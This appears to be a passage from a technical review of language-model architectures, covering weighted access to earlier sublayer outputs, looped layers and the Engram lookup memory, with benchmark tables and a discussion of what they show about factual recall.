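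h_l = α_0 · v_0 + α_1 · v_1 + … + α_(l−1) · v_(l−1)

α_i = exp(w_l · norm(v_i)) / Σ_j exp(w_l · norm(v_j))

Here *l* counts sublayers, v_0 is the token embedding, v_i is the output of sublayer *i*, and h_l is the input to sublayer *l*. Each sublayer has one learned vector, w_l. The weights add up to 1 and vary from token to token because the outputs do. Unlike LIMe, the design combines outputs only from the same token position. A version that uses fewer resources sums the outputs within each block of sublayers and weights those sums.

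Kimi Team compared the designs at five sizes, from 194 to 528 million active parameters (the ones a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token). The block version did about as well as a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. The team then trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It matched or beat the standard version on all 15 benchmarks. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, from 36.9% to 44.4%, but that benchmark has only 198 questions, all on difficult science. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports gains from the block version in other models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, including about 3 points on MMLU-Pro, where Kimi Team's model had gained nothing.

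In a 16-layer model, most sublayers gave the greatest weight to the output just before them. The embedding kept some weight throughout, especially in the input to attention, and a few layers drew on particular early outputs. These weights are averages over many tokens, so they don't show what information the model used.

One experiment suggests that more than word identity is involved. When each sublayer could use only the embedding and the last eight outputs, the loss was 1.764, barely better than the standard model's 1.766. With access to all outputs it was 1.737. The model therefore benefits from something that its more distant sublayers have computed. (The restricted version also has no ordinary residual stream to carry older outputs forward, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of reading them separately.)

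In *What Survives a Loop?*, Peng and Decker (2026) compared reading early outputs with rerunning layers in the same experiment. They trained models with about 127 million parameters on 3 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Some were decoders, like all the standard language models discussed so far, in which attention draws only on earlier tokens. Others were encoders, in which attention draws on tokens in both directions.

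| Model | One pass, plain sum | One pass, weighted outputs | Four passes, plain sum | Four passes, weighted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 32.2% | 41.0% | 35.5% | 45.7% |
| Decoder | 41.5% | 41.4% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

Direct access made no difference to the decoder with one pass and added about one point with four. That gain is doubtful, because when Peng and Decker added further training on definitions, on relations between concepts, or on both, the four-pass decoder did slightly worse with weighted outputs than with a plain sum. Running the layers four times helped the decoder more than direct access did, but it took four times the computation.

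### Lookup memories placed in early layers

If early layers spend much of their effort recognising names and phrases, a table could do some of that work for them. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built such a memory, called Engram, at DeepSeek and Peking University. At each position it takes the last two and the last three tokens, converts each sequence into row numbers in several large tables, and joins the rows it finds into one vector, e. A gate then decides how much of it to use:

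α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K · e) / √d )

output = α · W_V · e

Here h is the current hidden state, d is its dimension, W_K and W_V are learned matrices, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. After a small smoothing step, the model adds the output to the residual stream. The gate lets the model ignore a row that doesn't fit the context, which can happen when two phrases share a row.

Cheng and colleagues placed the same 1.6 billion parameters of memory tables in each layer of a 12-layer model in turn to find where they worked best. Layer 2 was best, with a loss of 1.770. Layer 1 was worse, and the benefit shrank as the memory moved deeper than layer 2. Dividing the tables between layers 2 and 6 gave a loss of 1.768. The model without a memory had a loss of 1.808, but it also had fewer parameters.

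Cheng and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. An early memory saves the model from assembling phrases itself, but the gate needs some context, which the hidden state lacks until attention has run at least once. The test measured how well the model predicted ordinary text, much of which is common phrases, so it doesn't show that layer 2 is the best place for facts.

Other developers have adopted similar memories. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram in layers 2 and 15, the same layers as in Cheng and colleagues' larger models. LongCat-Flash-Lite adds its lookups to the input embeddings, according to *FactorEngram* (2026). *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) studies lookups that enter the residual stream through a gate.

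### Recalling facts or recognising names

A lower loss can come from better handling of word identity, phrases or facts, so tests of factual recall are more informative than loss. The published results for LIMe and SATFormer include no separate score for recall without supporting text. The table shows factual recall results for Kimi Team's largest model and for a 27-billion-parameter model with Engram. The Engram model and its baseline have the same number of parameters, both in total and active per token.

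| Test | Standard | Attention Residuals | No memory | Engram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 69.9% | 71.8% | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| PopQA (recalling facts, many obscure) | – | – | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 73.5% | 74.6% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 76.3% | 78.0% | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 53.5% | 57.1% | 28.3% | 30.7% |

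Attention Residuals and Engram both improve TriviaQA scores by 1.9 points, but Engram makes almost no difference to PopQA. Attention Residuals helps more with mathematics than with TriviaQA, and Engram's largest gain in the table is in reasoning. This suggests that the main benefit is not better access to facts, which should improve these two tests of factual knowledge most.

Switching Engram off in a trained model gives stronger evidence that it stores facts. The model kept 29–44% of its original scores on tests of factual knowledge, including 29% on TriviaQA, but 81–93% on reading comprehension. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Engram is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

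The model may instead need Engram to recognise the names in a question. Engram's gates open most strongly at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "By the way". A model that can't identify Alexander will fail questions about him wherever it stores the facts, but in reading comprehension it can often match his name to the same words in the passage. The model also never ran without Engram in training, so removing it produces hidden states unlike those it was trained on. The baseline has no such memory and scores nearly as well on TriviaQA, so the experiment shows what this model came to depend on and may reveal little about where other models store facts.

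Recognizing entities in earlier layers could still help with two-hop questions. For the last tokens of names, the representations in layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the baseline. If the model identifies the source entity sooner, it might also find the bridge entity sooner and have more layers left to retrieve the second fact. Neither Kimi Team nor Cheng and colleagues report a test of two-hop questions about facts stored in the weights.

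Engram's tables can't supply the second fact directly, because the row numbers depend only on the tokens in the text, as *Let the Gate Decide* notes. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", no token names John Lennon, so the model never looks up the rows for "John Lennon". Running the Engram layer again on the same text would retrieve the same rows, so the model would have to write out "John Lennon" first. An early MLP is less limited, because it could respond to Lennon if it ran again on a later hidden state. The memory banks that Frey and colleagues added to their looped models are also less limited, because they have learned keys, which an inferred entity could in principle match.
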